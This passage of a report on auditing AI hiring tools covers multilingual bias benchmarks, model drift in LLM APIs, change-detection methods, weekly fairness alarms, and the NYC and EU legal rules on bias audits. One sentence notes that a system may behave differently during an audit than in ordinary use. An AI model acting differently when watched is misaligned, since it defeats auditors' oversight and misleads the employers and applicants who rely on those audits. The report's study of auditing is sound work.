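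The Indian results are similar. In English, LLaMA's bias score for disability rose from 0.11 on BBQ to 0.33 on the Indian version. Sarvam, an Indian model, scored close to zero on BBQ's ambiguous questions but showed bias on the Indian ones. Tomar and colleagues suspect it had seen BBQ in training. An advantage of a new local test is that models can't have memorised it yet.

They also tested five model families in seven Indian languages and found that bias scores were higher on average than in English. They translated the English questions by machine, translated them back, and compared the result with the original. If software rated the similarity at 0.75 or less out of 1, a person checked and corrected the translation. This is a practical way to cover many languages, but a translation can be accurate and still sound odd. All the questions started in English, so a stereotype about Tamils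 appears in the Assamese version whether or not people in Assam would recognise it.

The Indian benchmark's new measure, the stereotypical bias score, is the share of answers to ambiguous questions that fit the stereotype. A model that never answers "unknown" and picks one of the two people at random would score 0.5, so a high score can mean that the model is guessing. Comparing the number of answers for and against the stereotype, as BBQ does, avoids this problem.

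A third approach starts with stereotypes people know instead of an American test. SHADES, which Margaret Mitchell and many co-authors published in 2025, contains more than 300 stereotypes and covers 16 languages. Native and fluent speakers wrote down the stereotypes, recorded where people recognise them and which groups they target, and translated them into the other languages. Speakers of those languages then noted whether they recognised each stereotype too. Because SHADES didn't adapt an existing test, it has no share of dropped items to compare with the other two.

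The language models tested with SHADES reflected stereotypes across languages, though some languages and models showed much stronger bias than others. Because contributors marked where each stereotype is familiar, an auditor can see which ones are local and which are shared across countries. However, a few contributors can't speak for everyone who uses their language, and SHADES has nothing like the Korean survey to show how common a belief is.

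Governments have also begun testing models together in several languages. A 2025 exercise led by Singapore's AI safety institute covered ten languages, including Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. It tested safeguards against harms such as violent crime and privacy violations, not unequal treatment, but the participating governments could work together in the same way to build local bias tests.

### The case for universal tests

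Not every country needs a completely separate audit. All 25 of BBQ's gender templates could be used in both Korea and India without new target groups. At least 20 of the 25 disability templates and at least 20 of the 25 age templates could also be used in each country. Some stereotypes evidently exist in very different societies, and an auditor who ignored the existing tests would waste time rediscovering them.

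A model's biases can also persist across languages. Elbouanani and colleagues found that prompting models in Chinese or Russian did not remove their preference for Western countries. The methods are also general: counting how often a pair of applications gets different answers works the same way with Indian surnames as with American first names. With shared questions, auditors can also compare models and countries, which they can't do with separate local tests.

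The most serious universalist objection is about who decides what counts as bias. Jin and colleagues kept only 6 of BBQ's 25 sexual orientation templates for Korea. They discarded 10 as unsuitable, and their survey and comprehension checks removed another 9. They take this to mean that the Korean public holds fewer stereotypes about sexual orientation. But a majority vote is a poor way to identify bias against a minority, because a stereotype that most people don't recognise could still be familiar to gay Koreans, and an employer who holds it could still reject them.

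The same applies to practices that most people accept. If employers in a region routinely prefer one caste, people there may consider this normal, but applicants from other castes still lose jobs because of it. Auditors need local knowledge to find out which groups face discrimination, how people signal membership and what an insult sounds like, but they shouldn't use it to decide whether discrimination against a group matters.

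### What to reuse and what to rebuild

An auditor can therefore keep a good deal of the original audit. The table goes through the five things that can change.

| What changes | Reuse | Rebuild | Whom to ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | Software, formulas and sample-size rules | Base rates, selection rates and error rates for each group | Whoever keeps the local records |
| Task | The method for making and comparing pairs | The cases, the prompt and the choice of metric | People who do the work and people subject to the decisions |
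| Language | Existing questions, as a first draft | Translations, names and checks on any judge model | At least two native speakers, working separately |
| Social categories | Tests for gender, age and disability | The list of groups and the stereotypes about them | Members of those groups, as well as the general public |
| Law | Records of how the audit was done | Protected attributes and legal thresholds | A local lawyer |

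It makes sense to start with the easiest checks. The auditor can run the existing test on local cases and compare selection rates with those from the original site. If they differ, the auditor can use the formula at the start of this section to check whether a plausible change in base rates would explain the difference. Matching selection rates aren't enough to approve the tool, because error rates can change while selection rates stay the same.

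The next step is to ask local people which groups and signals the audit should cover, before showing them the original list, to find out what the list is missing. Native speakers can then sort the old questions, as the Korean team did, and write new ones to fill the gaps. If a judge model scores the answers, people also need to label a sample in the new language, because a judge that agrees well with people in English may not do so in another language.

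Computing is a small part of the cost of moving an audit, and people's time is a larger part. Running all 392,864 questions of the Indian benchmark once, in all eight languages, would cost about $500 at the average price per request in Arcuschin and colleagues' bias search. The Korean team started with 290 stereotypes and asked 100 people about each, which comes to 29,000 answers. At 15 seconds each, those answers would take about 120 hours, on top of the work of translating and writing the questions.

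Measuring error rates can take even longer. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true positive rates of 80% in one group and 70% in another, an auditor needs about 290 qualified people in each. If 40% of applicants are qualified, someone has to assess about 1,450 people in total. At ten minutes each, this takes roughly 240 hours. An employer that can't spare that time could start with a small trial in which people review every rejection, and add those reviews to the sample as they accumulate.

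## Keeping an audit true as the model changes

An employer's audit can go out of date even if the employer keeps using the tool in the same place and for the same jobs. Many tools send each application to a language model that another company runs, and that company can change or withdraw the model. An audit of such a tool therefore describes how the model answered on a particular date, but New York City, for example, lets employers rely on an audit for up to a year.

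### One audit repeated over 13 months

*Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) tested how long such a claim holds by simulating a venture capital fund. The prompt told a language model that it was an experienced investor, described a start-up and its founder, and asked whether to invest and how much, in euros. The start-up, an AI tool for learning languages, stayed the same while the founder's name and university changed.

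The 36 names suggested two genders and six origins, including French, Kurdish and Han Chinese. Three of the universities were elite (Harvard, Oxford and Tsinghua), and three were less prestigious ones in the same countries. Pairing each name with each university gave 216 founders, and each model judged each founder 25 times, for 5,400 answers per run.

The first round, in September 2025, covered four models. The second, a year later, added their successors and a model from a fifth provider, Anthropic. The third, five weeks after that, used six different start-up pitches. The three rounds took 248,400 calls in total.

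By the second round, only GPT-4.1 was still available under the same name and through the same route. The table shows how much more elite-university founders received on average, counting a refusal to invest as zero.

| Model audited in 2025 | What happened to it | Elite advantage, 2025 | Successor | Successor's elite advantage, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Answered differently under the same name | €16,950 | GPT-5.6-sol | €24,987 |
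| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Google shut it down | €32,141 | Gemini 3.7 Flash | €21,051 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | The host withdrew it from the service used | €31,421 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | €75,055 |
| Mistral Large 2411 | Mistral retired it | €24,084 | Mistral Large 2512 | €19,691 |

GPT-4.1's own elite advantage fell to €12,966, and its preference for French over White American names disappeared. The prompts were identical in both years, so a change in the audit can't explain the difference. A joint test of nine effects found a significant difference between the years (p = 0.005), but no single effect remained significant once Facchini allowed for the choice of names and for testing nine effects. The elite advantage fell by 0.10 standard deviations, but on this stricter test the study could reliably detect only changes of about 0.23 or more. The study therefore gives good evidence that the model's answers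 changed, but much weaker evidence about which preferences changed.

The preference for elite founders took a different form in the DeepSeek successor. Among founders who got funding, the advantage shrank from €30,435 to €9,403, but the gap in the share who got any funding grew from 7 to 33 percentage points. An auditor who checked only the amounts paid to funded founders would have reported an improvement.

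Elite founders did better on average in all 16 runs of the original pitch. Across six models and six pitches, the advantage was significant in 33 of 36 combinations, and all three exceptions came from GPT-5.6-sol. The size of the advantage was less stable. For Claude Fable 5.1, it rose from about €37,000 to €71,000 in five weeks, although the model's name did not change.

### Why the evidence expires

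Facchini distinguishes version drift from product drift. In version drift, the provider keeps the model but changes how it runs, for example by adding a safety filter. In product drift, the provider replaces or withdraws the model, sometimes without changing the name that customers use. In October 2026, for instance, Google began sending requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash. It announced this in a changelog, but a customer who looked only at the model's answers would not have known. The study cannot show which kind of drift affected GPT-4.1.

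On this account, how long an audit stays valid depends on who controls the model and whether other models share the bias. A provider can change a model that an employer rents, but an employer that runs an open-weight model on its own computers decides when the model changes, so its audit doesn't expire in this way. A bias that many models share may remain after the model is replaced, but the old measurement no longer gives its size.

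Providers also make few firm promises. Facchini read the public documents of the five providers and of Together AI, which hosted the DeepSeek models. Stated notice periods for retiring a model ranged from none to six months. OpenAI and Mistral each had a policy of six months' notice but gave three months for the models in the study. None of the contracts guaranteed that a specific model would stay the same.

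One proposed remedy is to audit a provider's successive models as a group. This is less promising than the results suggest. The study chose the preference for elite universities partly because it was large and common to all the models, and other biases may not persist. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, for example, GPT-3.5-turbo favoured white names while most newer models favoured Black ones. The preference for elite universities may also be justified, and the study doesn't claim it is unfair.

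The study has one author and covers one task. Facchini developed the theory after collecting the first two rounds of data. Three of the four successors were tested a year after the models they replaced, so the effects of time and replacement are hard to separate. Each model also had only one repeat run after five weeks, which is not enough to show how much its results normally vary.

### Recording versions and detecting changes

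Facchini also proposes that providers keep versions fixed and identify the version behind every answer. Employers can do part of this by choosing a dated version where one exists. With every answer, they should save the model name they requested, the version the provider reported, the date, the settings and the full prompt. The records from the 2025 round do not include the reported version, and OpenAI's usage history no longer goes back that far, so the only evidence that GPT-4.1 gave those answers is the code that requested them.

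A version record can still miss a change. For example, Claude Fable 5.1's answers shifted while its reported version stayed the same. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) describe a cheap additional check in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*. Their software sends a model the letter "x", asks for one token (a word or part of a word), and records the probabilities the model gave to the most likely tokens. These probabilities vary slightly between identical requests, so the software compares averages over time.

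The researchers checked 189 endpoints, meaning particular models at particular providers, every hour for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models and none at OpenAI's 19 endpoints. Hourly checks would cost $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 and $332 for two alternatives. But only 23% of the endpoints reachable through a large gateway returned the probabilities.

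A later method needs only the model's output text. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) look for short prompts for which two tokens are almost equally likely to come first in the model's answer. Even a small change to the model tends to make one token much more likely, so the answers stop alternating between the two. Over 23 days, 8 of 53 endpoints showed lasting changes. Together AI's changelog confirmed one of them, in which the company had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a different one.

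These alarms don't show whether the model's treatment of any group has changed. To find that out, the employer needs a fixed regression set, a collection of test cases that it runs the same way every time. For a hiring tool, the core would be pairs of applications with different names. The employer should rerun the set whenever the model or prompt changes, when the provider announces a retirement, and when the mix of applicants shifts.

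It also helps to include questions that outside events shouldn't affect. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election*, put more than 12,000 questions to 12 models almost daily from July to November 2024. They added 32 unrelated questions, on subjects such as maths and medicine, to help separate general model changes from reactions to the election. Answers drifted in some cases and shifted abruptly in others, and some of the shifts had no known explanation.

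### When the people change

A model can become less fair even if nobody changes it. Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, used data on 1.74 million operations in the US veterans' health system. They trained models on operations from 2013 to predict death, readmission and pneumonia within 30 days, then checked them every quarter from 2014 to 2023. The pneumonia model's accuracy fell for both Black and white patients, but faster for Black patients.

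Updating the models didn't reliably solve the problem. The researchers' software updated a model when its predictions became less reliable for patients overall. For pneumonia, this improved accuracy for both racial groups but didn't close the gap that had opened between them. For readmission, it brought the accuracy gap between men and women back to roughly its original size.

A gap between groups can also shrink because the model gets worse for one of them. The original pneumonia model's calibration became more similar for men and women because it got worse for men. Updating the model helped men more than women, which left a wider gap but better predictions. An auditor should therefore track each group's results as well as the gap between groups.

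### A weekly alarm

Suppose a tool screens 400 men and 400 women a week, and its original audit found selection rates of 50% and 47%. If nothing changes, the weekly gap will still vary by chance, with a standard deviation of

√(0.50 × 0.50/400 + 0.47 × 0.53/400) = 3.5 percentage points.

An alarm set to go off above a gap of 5 points would give about 15 false alarms a year. Raising the limit to 10 points would still leave a 70% chance of at least one false alarm that year. A limit of 13.6 points, three standard deviations above the original gap, would reduce that chance to about 7%. But if the true gap rose to 8 points, this alarm would take 18 weeks on average to detect the change.

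A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, is faster because it adds up small excesses from week to week. Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, applies one to selection-rate gaps, though only on a simulated shift. This CUSUM adds up any excess over 11 points (a 10-point limit plus 1 point of slack) and raises an alarm when the total passes 10.

The employer in this example tolerates a gap of 5 points and allows half a point of slack. Each week it updates the total:

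new total = max(0, old total + gap − 5.5)

An alarm goes off when the total passes 12. In the table, the provider changes the model at the start of week 4.

| Week | Men selected | Women selected | Gap | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 48% | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 52% | 44% | 8 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 49% | 47% | 2 | 0 |
| 4 | 51% | 42% | 9 | 3.5 |
| 5 | 50% | 43% | 7 | 5.0 |
| 6 | 49% | 39% | 10 | 9.5 |
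| 7 | 51% | 42% | 9 | 13.0 (alarm) |

The bad week before the change has no lasting effect, but four moderately bad weeks in a row set off the alarm. By a standard approximation, this rule gives a false alarm about once every 12 years and detects a true gap of 8 points in five to six weeks on average.

After an alarm, the employer should check the version log and rerun the regression set. If more of the paired applications now get different verdicts that disadvantage women, the model or prompt is the likely cause. If the results match the earlier ones, the applicants may have changed, and the employer can check whether a plausible change in base rates would explain the gap.

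Small groups need to be measured over longer periods. With 40 men and 40 women a week, the standard deviation would be 11 points, so monthly or quarterly totals would be more useful. If 20 groups each had an independent alarm like this one, the employer would get a false alarm about every seven months.

Confidence intervals have a similar problem when someone checks them every week. Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring of Static Fairness*, distinguish error bounds that hold at a single time from bounds that hold at all times simultaneously. A monitor that can raise an alarm after any decision needs the second kind.

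Thresholds also have to suit the amount of data. In *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, Singh (2026) tested common alarms for changes in a model's input data. One alarm, the population stability index, used the same threshold for every batch size. With 50 cases a day and no real change, it went off on all 30 days of the test, but with 250 cases a day it went off less than once a month. Singh also reports that correcting for multiple tests reduced false alarms from other detectors, but the counts in the detailed tables are the same with and without the correction.

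### What continuous auditing costs

Software can now do much of this auditing continuously. *FairMon* (2026) describes a tool that tracks fairness measures over time and plots them to show violations. In tests reported in *Stream-Based Monitoring of Algorithmic Fairness* (2025), early alerts significantly reduced the number of decisions that an unfair system made.

Monitoring one product is usually affordable. A run of 5,400 calls would cost about $7 at the average price per request in Arcuschin and colleagues' bias search, or about $360 a year if repeated weekly. Broad studies cost much more. Cen and colleagues spent about $33,500, plus $11,300 in research credits. Chauvin and colleagues report that another project, which ran a general benchmark on five models four times a day, stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

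It therefore makes sense to run the cheap change check every hour or day, review selection rates weekly, and run the full audit only when something changes. An occasional scheduled audit is still worthwhile in case the alarms miss a change. Query-saving methods can lower the cost further, but someone still has to investigate each alarm.

### Tuning to the test

A team that sees the same test every week may improve the score without making the tool fairer, even without intending to. Suppose the team tries 20 prompts that all have a true gap of 3 points, and each measurement has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 1 point. The smallest measured gap will be about 1.1 points on average. The team will think that prompt is much fairer, but its gap on new cases will be about 3 points.

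A second set of cases, hidden from the people adjusting the tool, can show whether an improvement extends beyond the cases they have seen. The auditor can draw this set from recent applications and replace it after a few uses. If the gap falls from 6 points to 1 on the familiar cases but only to 5 on the new ones, most of the improvement is limited to the familiar cases. The auditor should also vary the measure, since a bias can move from one measure to another, as it did in DeepSeek's successor.

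Forbidding a provider to change its model's answers on the audited cases is too restrictive. Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates*, point out that an earlier proposal of this kind used enough cases to reconstruct the model, which effectively ruled out any meaningful update. They instead look for updated models that keep the same gap in selection rates. This gives the provider much more freedom but requires it to tell the auditor what kinds of model it might switch to. The auditor would still need to check error rates.

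A system may also behave differently during an audit than in ordinary use. Auditors usually check for this by comparing its audit answers with records of ordinary use.

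## What the law asks of a bias audit and how it has been enforced

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, requires employers that use automated hiring tools to renew their bias audits every year. The law specifies what the audit must calculate but doesn't limit how large the gap between groups can be. The European Union's AI Act requires companies to look for bias but doesn't specify a calculation. Older discrimination laws in the United States and Europe leave courts and equality bodies to judge each case on its facts.

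| Law | What the company must calculate | Limit on the gap | Who acts on the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City, Local Law 144 | Impact ratios by sex, race/ethnicity and both combined | None | The city, mostly after complaints |
| EU AI Act, for hiring tools and other high-risk systems | The Act names no metric, and the standard on bias is still a draft | None | National authorities |
| US employment discrimination law | No set audit, though lawsuits usually compare selection rates | The four-fifths rule of thumb | Courts and the EEOC |
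| EU equality law | No set audit | No fixed number | Courts and national equality bodies |

### What New York City requires

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) wrote the detailed rules and enforces them. Its final rule limits the law to tools whose score, ranking or recommendation is the employer's only criterion, counts for more than any other criterion, or overrules other conclusions, including those made by people. For example, an employer needs an audit if it gives a tool's score half the weight and splits the rest between an interview and a test, but not if it gives the score and the interview 40% each. *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of how employers responded to the law, points out that two employers can therefore use identical models and have different duties.

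For a tool that selects people, the auditor calculates 23 impact ratios, one for each of two sexes, seven race/ethnicity categories and their 14 combinations. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with a scoring rate, the share of a group that scores above the median for all applicants.

The median score can be a poor guide to who gets an interview. If 500 people apply from each of two groups, and half of each group scores above the median, the impact ratio the audit must report is 1. But if the employer interviews only the top 100, and 70 of them come from group A, the interview rates are 14% for group A and 6% for group B. The audit doesn't have to report the ratio of those rates, which is 0.43.

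An auditor may leave out the ratio for any category that makes up less than 2% of the data. In the rule's worked example of a selection tool, with 2,571 applicants, only one of the 23 ratios is below 0.8. That ratio is for Native American women. The tool selected 7 of the 17, and the group is small enough to leave out. The exemption makes statistical sense, because even if the tool were as likely to select these women as members of the most selected group, chance would put their ratio below 0.8 about a quarter of the time. The auditor must still publish the group's size and selection rate, so readers can work out the ratio.

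But a percentage is a strange way to define a small group. In an audit of 100,000 applicants, the auditor could leave out the ratio for a group of 1,900, even though that is enough people for a precise estimate. The rule's other example has only 168 applicants, so the four Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander men make up more than 2% of the total and the auditor has to include them.

An employer may also rely on an audit of data pooled from other companies if it contributed its own data or has never used the tool. The rule sets no minimum contribution, so a company's own decisions may hardly affect the figures it publishes. Pooling can also hide adverse impact at individual positions, as Bommasani and colleagues found in the pymetrics records.

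The auditor may use test data if there are too few real records for a "statistically significant bias audit". The rule doesn't define that phrase, and its meaning isn't obvious, because statistical significance applies to a gap between groups, not to an audit.

The auditor must not have worked on the tool or have a financial interest in the employer or vendor. Before using the tool, the employer must post a summary of the results on its website and give candidates at least ten business days' notice.

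### What employers published

For *Null Compliance*, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in autumn 2023, spending up to half an hour on each. They found 18 audits and 13 notices to candidates. Most of these employers hire Cornell graduates, so the results might differ in other industries.

An outsider can't tell how many of the 95% of employers without a posted audit broke the law, because employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their tools and don't have to publish their reasoning. A company with no audit on its website might not use such a tool, might believe the law doesn't cover its tool, or might be ignoring the law. The researchers call this situation "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered their follow-up questions, 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

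Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in these audits were below 0.8. Selective publication could explain much of this. In a companion study, auditors told interviewers that many tools on the market violate the four-fifths rule, and several said they had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Employers have a reason to withhold a bad ratio, since a rejected applicant could use it as evidence in court. The city's fines are $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, at most about $547,500 a year for one continuing violation, and a discrimination suit could cost far more.

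Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected 116 audits published by early November 2024 and found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of them. This is a share of audits, while the earlier 2.3% was a share of individual ratios, so both can be true. If each ratio had a 2.3% chance of falling below 0.8 and the ratios were independent, about 42% of audits with all 23 ratios would contain at least one below 0.8.

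Missing data are a bigger problem. In 83% of the audits, the employer didn't know the race or sex of some applicants. If x people are missing, a group's true selection rate must lie between two extremes:

lowest = selected/(applicants + x)

highest = (selected + x)/(applicants + x)

The city's example includes 250 people of unknown race. The tool selected 170 of the 390 applicants known to be Black, for a ratio of 0.84. In the extreme case where all 250 were Black, the ratio could be anywhere from 0.51 to 1.27, depending on how many of them the tool selected. A milder assumption is that the 250 had the same racial mix as everyone else. About 38 would then be Black, and the ratio would fall to 0.77 if the tool had rejected all 38.

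Across the published audits, Gerchick and colleagues found that 70% of ratios could be below 0.8 under the extreme assumption and 28% under the milder one. Both figures are worst cases, because they assume the tool rejected every missing person in the group. They show that many of the reassuring ratios are uncertain, but not that the tools are biased.

Some of the published numbers contain no information about the tool. About 16% of the audit reports used test data, and in at least one case the applicants' scores came from a random-number generator. More than half of the audits had a ratio above 1, which is impossible if the auditor divides by the highest rate, as the rule requires. The researchers could find a 2024 follow-up report for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023, although the law requires a new audit every year the tool stays in use.

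### How the city enforced the law

The New York State Comptroller examined the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective" in a December 2025 report, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The DCWP had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the state's auditors found at least 17 when they reviewed the same companies.

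These are potential violations, and an investigation might not confirm all of them. But it is hard to attribute the difference to stricter judgment alone, because the DCWP had skipped its formal review procedure and had not consulted the city's technology office. Timko and Schmidt explain in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the 17 potential violations concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and whether employers had posted the results properly.

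The city relied mainly on complaints to enforce the law, and it received very few. The low number is weak evidence that employers were complying, because applicants often don't know that software screened them, and those who do may not succeed in filing a complaint. When the state's auditors made test calls to the city's 311 hotline, 75% of the calls never reached the DCWP, and one caller was told to take the complaint to the employer.

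The DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources had led it to rely on complaints. Of the 13 recommendations, it accepted ten in full and one in part, including those for better complaint handling and closer review of audits. It declined to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without them, or to investigate all the potential violations the state had found. Timko and Schmidt, who write for a consultancy that conducts these audits, expect more structured enforcement. The DCWP's refusals are a reason to doubt this, because an employer that publishes nothing will rarely attract a complaint.

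The city has since passed one related law, New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026), which orders a study of how algorithmic tools affect the city's own employees, including how the city hires them. It does not change the audit requirements.

### What the EU requires

The AI Act classifies hiring tools as high-risk. Article 10 requires the provider, usually the company that develops the system, to examine its training, validation and testing data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take appropriate measures against them. New York's law instead concerns a tool's actual decisions. A provider could have a representative dataset and still build a model that rejects too many qualified women. Other parts of the Act, such as the duty to monitor a system after its release, would have to address that.

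The Act doesn't specify how to measure bias. The EU's data protection law doesn't either, as *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (2026) points out. Providers and standards bodies are left to choose the metric, and the choice ultimately depends on how discrimination law is interpreted.

European auditors also face the problem of missing group labels. Data protection law restricts the use of sensitive data such as ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation, though not of sex or age. As adopted in 2024, the AI Act let providers of high-risk systems use sensitive data to detect and correct bias if this was strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic data, wouldn't work. They had to protect the data, keep it from outsiders, record why they needed it, and delete it once they had corrected the bias.

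*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the EU's AI Act in July 2026. It added Article 4a, which gives companies a new legal basis for using sensitive data to detect bias, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The European Commission had proposed extending this permission, with safeguards, to providers and users of all AI systems, which would help an employer check a tool it bought.

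The amendment also postponed the high-risk duties, which were due to start in August 2026. For hiring tools and other systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses, they now start on 2 December 2027, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* by the Slovenian regulator AKOS. The Commission had wanted the duties to start once supporting measures such as technical standards were ready, but the final text sets fixed dates, so companies will have to comply even if the standard on bias is late.

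### What the draft standard settles

That standard is prEN 18283, which reached the draft stage in November 2026. According to its published scope in DIN's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), it defines concepts, measures and requirements for assessing and treating bias. It covers bias in any data used to build or test a system and bias from the algorithm's design, so a company that follows it will have to examine more than its training data.

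The scope gives companies considerable freedom to decide what counts as bias. It includes bias that is "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer according to their specification", the deployer being the organisation that uses the system. If a vendor specified only that true positive rates should match across groups, a large gap in selection rates would not be unwanted under its specification. Discrimination law would still apply, and the requirements may go further, since the word "includes" allows for other kinds of bias. But the scope contains no required metric or maximum gap.

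A related draft on risk management, prEN 18228, takes the same approach more explicitly. It requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but doesn't specify acceptable levels, according to StandICT.eu's *prEN 18228 AI Risk Management*.

These choices matter because a harmonised standard has legal effect. CEN and CENELEC, two private standards organisations, draft the text at the European Commission's request. If the Commission approves it and publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, the law presumes that a company following the standard complies with the requirements the standard covers. The Commission told the European Ombudsman in February 2026 that it can reject a standard that falls short of the law but can't interfere in its technical content. Seven Commission officials follow the drafting committee as observers.

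The Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, was looking into one from the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory. The group argued that a few large companies dominate the drafting and that the public can't find out whom the experts work for. It had asked the Commission for the experts' affiliations, and the Commission said it held no documents containing them.

The European Ombudsman found no maladministration in its decision of 25 November, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026). It accepted that the Commission reviews the standards properly and is working to involve more civil society groups. Two days later, the Ombudsman announced suggestions for making the development of standards more open, though these don't bind the standards organisations (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for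 AI*, 2026). Knowing who wrote a standard is useful if it lets companies define unwanted bias, because those companies' employees may have written it.

### US federal policy and the Workday case

The US federal government has reduced its enforcement of disparate-impact liability, for which bias audits produce relevant evidence. Under this liability, an employer can break the law by using a neutral-looking practice that disadvantages a group, even unintentionally, unless the employer can justify the practice. In April 2025, the president ordered agencies to give this enforcement low priority, and the EEOC then moved to close its pending disparate-impact complaints.

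Individuals can still sue over disparate impact, because Congress wrote it into employment law in 1991 and an order can't repeal a statute. New York's audits don't depend on federal policy, because the city's rule contains its own formulas. But *Null Compliance* describes the risk of EEOC enforcement as one of the pressures that were supposed to make employers improve their tools after a bad audit, and that pressure is now much weaker.

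The July 2025 order against "woke" AI in government uses "bias" in another sense. It directs federal agencies to buy only language models that are truth-seeking and ideologically neutral, and it treats efforts to promote diversity, equity and inclusion as a threat to both. It doesn't set a test or a maximum score. A vendor that sells to both federal agencies and New York employers might therefore have to document political neutrality for the agencies and impact ratios for the employers.

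The main test of disparate impact for AI hiring tools is a private lawsuit against Workday. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs through the company's software and got none. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. Workday argued that it wasn't his employer. In July 2024 a federal judge in California let the case proceed on the theory that Workday acted as an agent of the employers, who had delegated some of their applicant screening to it. In May 2025 the judge allowed other applicants aged 40 and over to join Mobley's age discrimination claim.

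These early rulings were about who can sue whom and didn't decide whether the software discriminates. They matter for audits because New York's law puts duties only on employers and employment agencies, while the agency theory could make a vendor liable too. The case also involves age, which New York's requirements don't cover, so an employer could publish all 23 ratios every year without checking for age bias.

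### Outside audits of Facebook job advertisements

In Europe, two equality bodies have relied on tests by outsiders to make findings of discrimination. The campaign group Global Witness bought Facebook advertisements that linked to real job vacancies and asked only that Facebook show them to adults in a given country. Facebook chose which adults saw each advertisement, and its standard reports to advertisers gave the share of men and women in the audience.

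Facebook showed advertisements for mechanics mostly to men and those for preschool teachers mostly to women. All the advertisements had the same target audience, so the mix of Facebook users can't explain why the results were skewed in opposite directions. The algorithm may have learned from differences in what men and women click on, but whatever the reason, a woman who never sees a vacancy loses the chance to apply.

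In February 2025 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found that Meta, Facebook's owner, had discriminated by sex in showing job advertisements to Dutch users. France's Defender of Rights reached a similar conclusion in October 2025 and called it indirect discrimination, the European counterpart of disparate impact. Neither decision binds Meta as a court judgment would. Both bodies could reach their findings without a fixed threshold because the skew was large and Meta did not justify it.

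This kind of audit worked because anyone can buy an advertisement and Facebook reports who saw it. An outsider can't send thousands of test applications through an employer's private screening tool and read the scores. Local Law 144 doesn't give outsiders that access, so the public sees only the summary the employer posts.

### Fixed tests or case-by-case judgment

The best argument for a fixed numerical test is that it is easy to enforce. An agency with few staff can check a ratio against a limit much faster than it can judge whether a company's own definition of bias is reasonable. Companies would also know in advance what they must achieve, and it would be harder for them to try several metrics and report the one they pass. *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act* (2025) calls the lack of specific metrics a critical gap and sketches a framework of quantified criteria to fill it. Equinet's guide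 for European equality bodies, *How to use the Artificial Intelligence Act to investigate AI bias* (2025), lists "ambiguity in thresholds" among the open challenges for those bodies.

The objection is that no single number suits every case. In New York City's *Public Comments Proposed Rules Related to Automated Employment Decision Tools*, one commenter warned that an audit consisting only of impact ratios would be misleading, because the ratios don't measure whether the scores are valid. A tool that picks people at random could have a ratio of 1, higher than the 0.75 that might come from a tool that accurately measures a skill the job requires.

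A limit also encourages companies to aim for the number. If a tool selects 500 of 1,000 men and 390 of 1,000 women, the ratio is 0.78. Selecting ten more women at random would raise it to 0.80 without making the tool better at recognising qualified women. An employer that did this by adjusting women's test scores would break US law, which has banned adjusting scores by race or sex since 1991.

Judging case by case lets courts consider whether the employer needs the practice and whether a less harmful alternative exists. But it is slow and usually happens after the harm. Mobley first sued in February 2023, and it took more than two years just to decide that others could join him. A test that depends on all the circumstances also gives little help to a company that wants to know whether its tool is lawful before using it.

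A law can specify how a bias audit calculates its ratios without setting a ratio that decides whether the employer passes. An employer with a low ratio would then have to explain the gap and look for alternatives, and a court or agency would judge the explanation. New York already specifies the calculation, but it doesn't require employers to take these steps after a bad result.

The main problems with New York's law come from employers' discretion over scope, the quality of the data and weak checking. Adding a pass mark would not solve these problems and could make some of them worse, because an employer with a ratio of 0.7 would have even more reason to decide that the law doesn't cover its tool. Gerchick and colleagues recommend a central public archive of audits, a standard format, a version number for each tool and coverage of more protected groups. Separate ratios for each position,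 calculated at the cutoff the employer actually uses, would also help. Requiring employers to state publicly that they are claiming an exemption would help too, because regulators would then know which claims to check.
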